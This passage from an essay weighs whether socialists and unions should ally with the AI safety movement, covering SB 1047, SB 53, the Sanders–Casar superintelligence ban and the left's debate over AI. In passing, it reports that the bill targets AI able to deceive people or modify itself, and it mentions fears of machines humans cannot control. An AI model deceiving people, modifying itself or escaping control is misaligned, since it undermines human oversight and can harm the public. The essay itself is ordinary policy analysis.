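SB 1047 was their first major shared campaign. The 2024 California bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut the models down, and protect staff who reported dangers. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored it with a youth group and an economic justice group. The Service Employees International Union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk supported it, while Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen opposed it. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

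A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. He then vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, a priority for California's union federation. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose information, whereas the unions' bill would have limited managers' power over their staff. An alliance could fail if politicians kept giving one side what it wanted and the other side left.

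The two movements have been more successful at blocking policies they oppose. In July 2025 the United States Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a spending bill, after opposition from unions, safety groups and many Republican state officials. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, saw a broader coalition forming but said it is easy for everyone to agree on what they don't want.

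Data centres have divided the left. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to halt their construction until Congress passed a law to protect working families, civil rights and humanity's future, according to Noor, in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. Sanders warned that Congress was unprepared for the changes already under way. The bill would also stop exports of advanced chips to countries without laws that protect workers and guard against extinction. It combined the aims of socialists and the AI safety movement more closely than any other proposal, but construction unions have lobbied against bans on building data centres.

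Sanders went further in September, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, accuses "AI oligarchs" of building machines that humans cannot control.

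*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of their bill, covers any system that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. News reports mostly described a narrower ban, on AI that exceeds human abilities. Under the bill, nobody could legally build AGI in the United States, so it would do much of what socialists need even though its sponsors talk mainly about loss of control. But it would not stop a company from automating one occupation at a time with separate, narrower systems. The bill also forbids certain warning signs, which Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify itself, but not the ability to replace workers.

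Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would stop development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and companies would then need the department's approval to release such systems. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek a worldwide ban by treaty. In an interview with Cappelletti (2026) for *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Sanders compared this to Ronald Reagan's nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union.

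Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. But the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the bill's sponsors without endorsing the ban and asked for a "more measured approach". Cappelletti gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it had not become law by early December 2026. A Democratic majority might not pass it either. A month before the bill was introduced, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) reported that other Democrats had shown little interest in the left's proposals on AI.

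The bill doesn't cover ownership, which Sanders addresses in his separate proposal for a public wealth fund. Socialists would need something like both the bill and the fund, because a company that met every safety rule could still use AI to make its workers unnecessary.

The widest alliance appeared in public on 15 September 2026, at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) reports that FLI organised it to press Congress for faster action. Liz Shuler, who leads the largest American union federation, appeared alongside Sanders and Weingarten. So did Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Amy Kremer, an organiser of the rally that preceded the 2021 attack on the Capitol. In *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026), the World Socialist Web Site accuses Sanders and the unions of joining hands with "the fascist right".

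This criticism deserves some weight. Workers' strength depends on solidarity across national borders, and Bannon has spent years attacking immigrants. A worldwide ban also needs cooperation with China, which many of his supporters distrust. But the ban may not pass without Republican votes, and sharing a platform with Bannon once doesn't commit a union to the rest of his programme. The alliance becomes riskier if unions start dropping demands, such as public ownership, to keep their new partners comfortable.

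### Is the left ignoring AI?

In February 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans started a dispute with an essay in Transformer, a newsletter about AI. *The left is missing out on AI* accuses left-wing intellectuals of treating AI as a fraud that they don't need to understand. He quotes four left-leaning magazines that describe chatbots as little more than machines for predicting or rearranging words, and he quotes the writer Cory Doctorow calling AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". He traces much of this view to the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean.

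Bender's claim is about the nature of meaning, but many people have taken it as a prediction of what AI will be able to do. Kagan-Kans compares them to conservatives who said carbon dioxide made up too little of the atmosphere to matter. In autumn 2025 the magazine n+1 predicted that AI's rapid improvement would stall, a few weeks before companies released three much stronger models. Kagan-Kans admits people had reasons for doubt. Technology investors had just spent a decade promoting cryptocurrency, and executives who say their product might destroy the world look insincere when they keep building it.

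The journalist Brian Merchant disagreed in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. Polls show that more Americans worry about AI than welcome it, local campaigns have often blocked data centres, and the public supported the Hollywood strikes. Merchant credits left-wing and liberal critics with much of this and suspects that people who call them ignorant want to change the subject. He describes Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter. Effective altruism, a movement for doing the most good with one's money or career, has funded much of AI safety. Aftermath, a worker-owned website, also rejects calls for the left to embrace AI, because employers are forcing it on people who don't want it.

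Catherine Bracy leads TechEquity, a group that coordinates more than 40 left-leaning organisations on AI policy in California. In *The Critics are Right*, she mostly sides with Kagan-Kans, although she finds Merchant persuasive. She thinks AI is changing society whether or not AGI is close, so progressives need a programme for it. She blames the industry's behaviour for much of the public's hostility, and complains that progressives talk about corporate governance while the right talks about children, relationships and the dignity of work.

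Bracy also describes friction with the safety movement, whose groups she says have more money than hers and "seem to save their harshest critiques for us". Yet she helped write the Pro-Human AI Declaration at an FLI conference in New Orleans, in a room where 97% of the people were new to her. They included religious leaders and a mother whose child had died after an encounter with a chatbot. She was surprised by how much they agreed.

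Kagan-Kans is right about the technology, and progress since he wrote has made the autocomplete view harder to defend. Merchant is right that the left has influenced what people think of AI. But neither point helps socialists decide what to do about full automation. Campaigners can block a data centre because of its water use without having any plan for a time when employers no longer need workers. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) usefully suggests that British progressives stop dismissing AI and use public anger to demand a share of the gains.

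By September Merchant had found a way to work with people whose main fear was that AI would exterminate humanity. He still rejected that fear and blamed the companies that direct AI, but he thought it might help the movement against them. A coalition can survive that disagreement while it is trying to stop something. It would struggle if a company produced convincing evidence that its system was safe, because those who feared extermination might be satisfied while Merchant's side would still object to how the company meant to use it.

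### What kind of alliance would make sense?

"Natural ally" overstates how much the two movements share. The safety movement includes people who want a worldwide ban, people who want modest rules, and people who hope to build AGI themselves. Socialists disagree about whether AGI is possible and whether it would be welcome. The leverage argument gives socialists good reason to join campaigns for a pause or a ban, for whistleblower protection, and for keeping humans in charge of weapons. It gives them much less reason to support a laboratory for its careful alignment research, or to defer to safety experts about who should own AGI.

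Socialists could ask for something in return for their support. Unions might back a ban on superintelligence if safety groups backed public votes in AI companies and limits on using AI to break strikes. Safety campaigners who care only about extinction would still have a reason to agree, because workers who can shut down a port or a power station could help enforce the ban.

Workers have gained from limited alliances before. Lord Ashley, a Tory aristocrat, spent years leading the parliamentary campaign for the ten-hour day, which Marx and Engels later cited as a victory for the working class. He opposed the workers' wider aims, and in 1840 he had described socialism and Chartism, the mass movement to win working men the vote, as the two great demons of the age. Factory workers accepted his help with the working day, and many kept campaigning for the vote.
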